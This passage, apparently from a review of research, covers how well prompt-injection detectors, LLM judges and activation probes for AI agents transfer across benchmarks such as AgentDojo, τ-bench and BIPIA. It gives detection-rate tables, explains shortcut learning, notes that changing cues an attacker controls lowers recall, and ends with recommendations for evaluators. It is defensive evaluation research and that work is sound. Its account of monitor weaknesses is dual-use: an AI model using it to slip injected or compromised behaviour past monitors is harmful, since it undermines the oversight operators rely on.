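Other recent transfer tests cover detectors that look for injected text, not for compromised runs. A trace detector that reads observations can learn the same shortcuts as these detectors.

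In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released filters, which check each tool output before the agent reads it, and two language-model judges on three benchmarks. To get outputs that were certain to contain no injections, Liu replayed the correct tool calls supplied with AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running an agent. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows the share of injections that some of the detectors caught when the threshold allowed 1% false positives on each benchmark.

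| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

A filter's rank on BIPIA is almost unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo (rank correlation 0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation is only 0.28 even between the two agent benchmarks. False alarms are more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67. At its default threshold, PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password has changed.

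The format of the training text seems to matter more than the attacks in it. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its score on that benchmark. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs that had no detectable overlap with any of the three benchmarks.

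In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test data, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Reweighting the training examples and several other standard remedies did not close the gap.

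A probe can pass a test without information from the model it is supposed to monitor. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the text. On the usual AgentDojo test, where the clean examples are other moments from attacked runs, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. When the clean examples came from the same moment in clean runs of the same task, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a probe for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The probe's near-perfect result is consistent with it reacting to any overlaid text, malicious or not.

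Kale and Vishwanath then added matched clean examples to the training data. For each attack, they included the same moment without the injection, and a harmless notice with the attack's formatting. In applications missing from the training data, the probe then flagged a median of 6% of injection-free moments, down from 70%. But it also caught only 58% of plainly worded attacks, down from 95%, even though it ranked these attacks better than before. The added examples fixed the shortcut but not the threshold problem, because the default threshold had become too strict.

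Trace benchmarks could use the same idea by pairing each compromised run with a clean run and an unsuccessful attack on the same task. Abbasi and colleagues similarly propose that hard negatives should share the templates of attacked runs and that attack texts should vary more.

### Recommendations for evaluators

Few published evaluations would reveal that a detector fails to carry over. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined, six include no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five include only a partial one. Detectors that rely on cues an attacker controls lose recall when those cues change, but only one of the eleven evaluations includes an attacker who adapts to the detector.

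Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations, which in condensed form are:

- Report precision at stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, alongside AUROC.
- Say which clean runs each precision figure uses, and give false-positive rates for each kind of clean run and recall for each attack pattern.
- Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split with many new tools.
- Set thresholds without the test data, and hide tool names at random in training if new tools are likely.
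- Include a simple word-based baseline, and check what happens when cues under the attacker's control change.
- Compare every transferred detector with one trained on the target benchmark, and explain how unsuccessful attacks are labelled.
- Put untrained judges through the same tests, using their own decision rules.

The word-based baseline is probably the easiest of these to add, and it would have exposed the shortcuts in both AgentDrift and AgentDojo. The most useful step for operators is to run the detector on their own agents' traces and have people check a sample of the results, including unflagged runs, before relying on its alerts. They should repeat the check after adding tools, because the old threshold may no longer fit.
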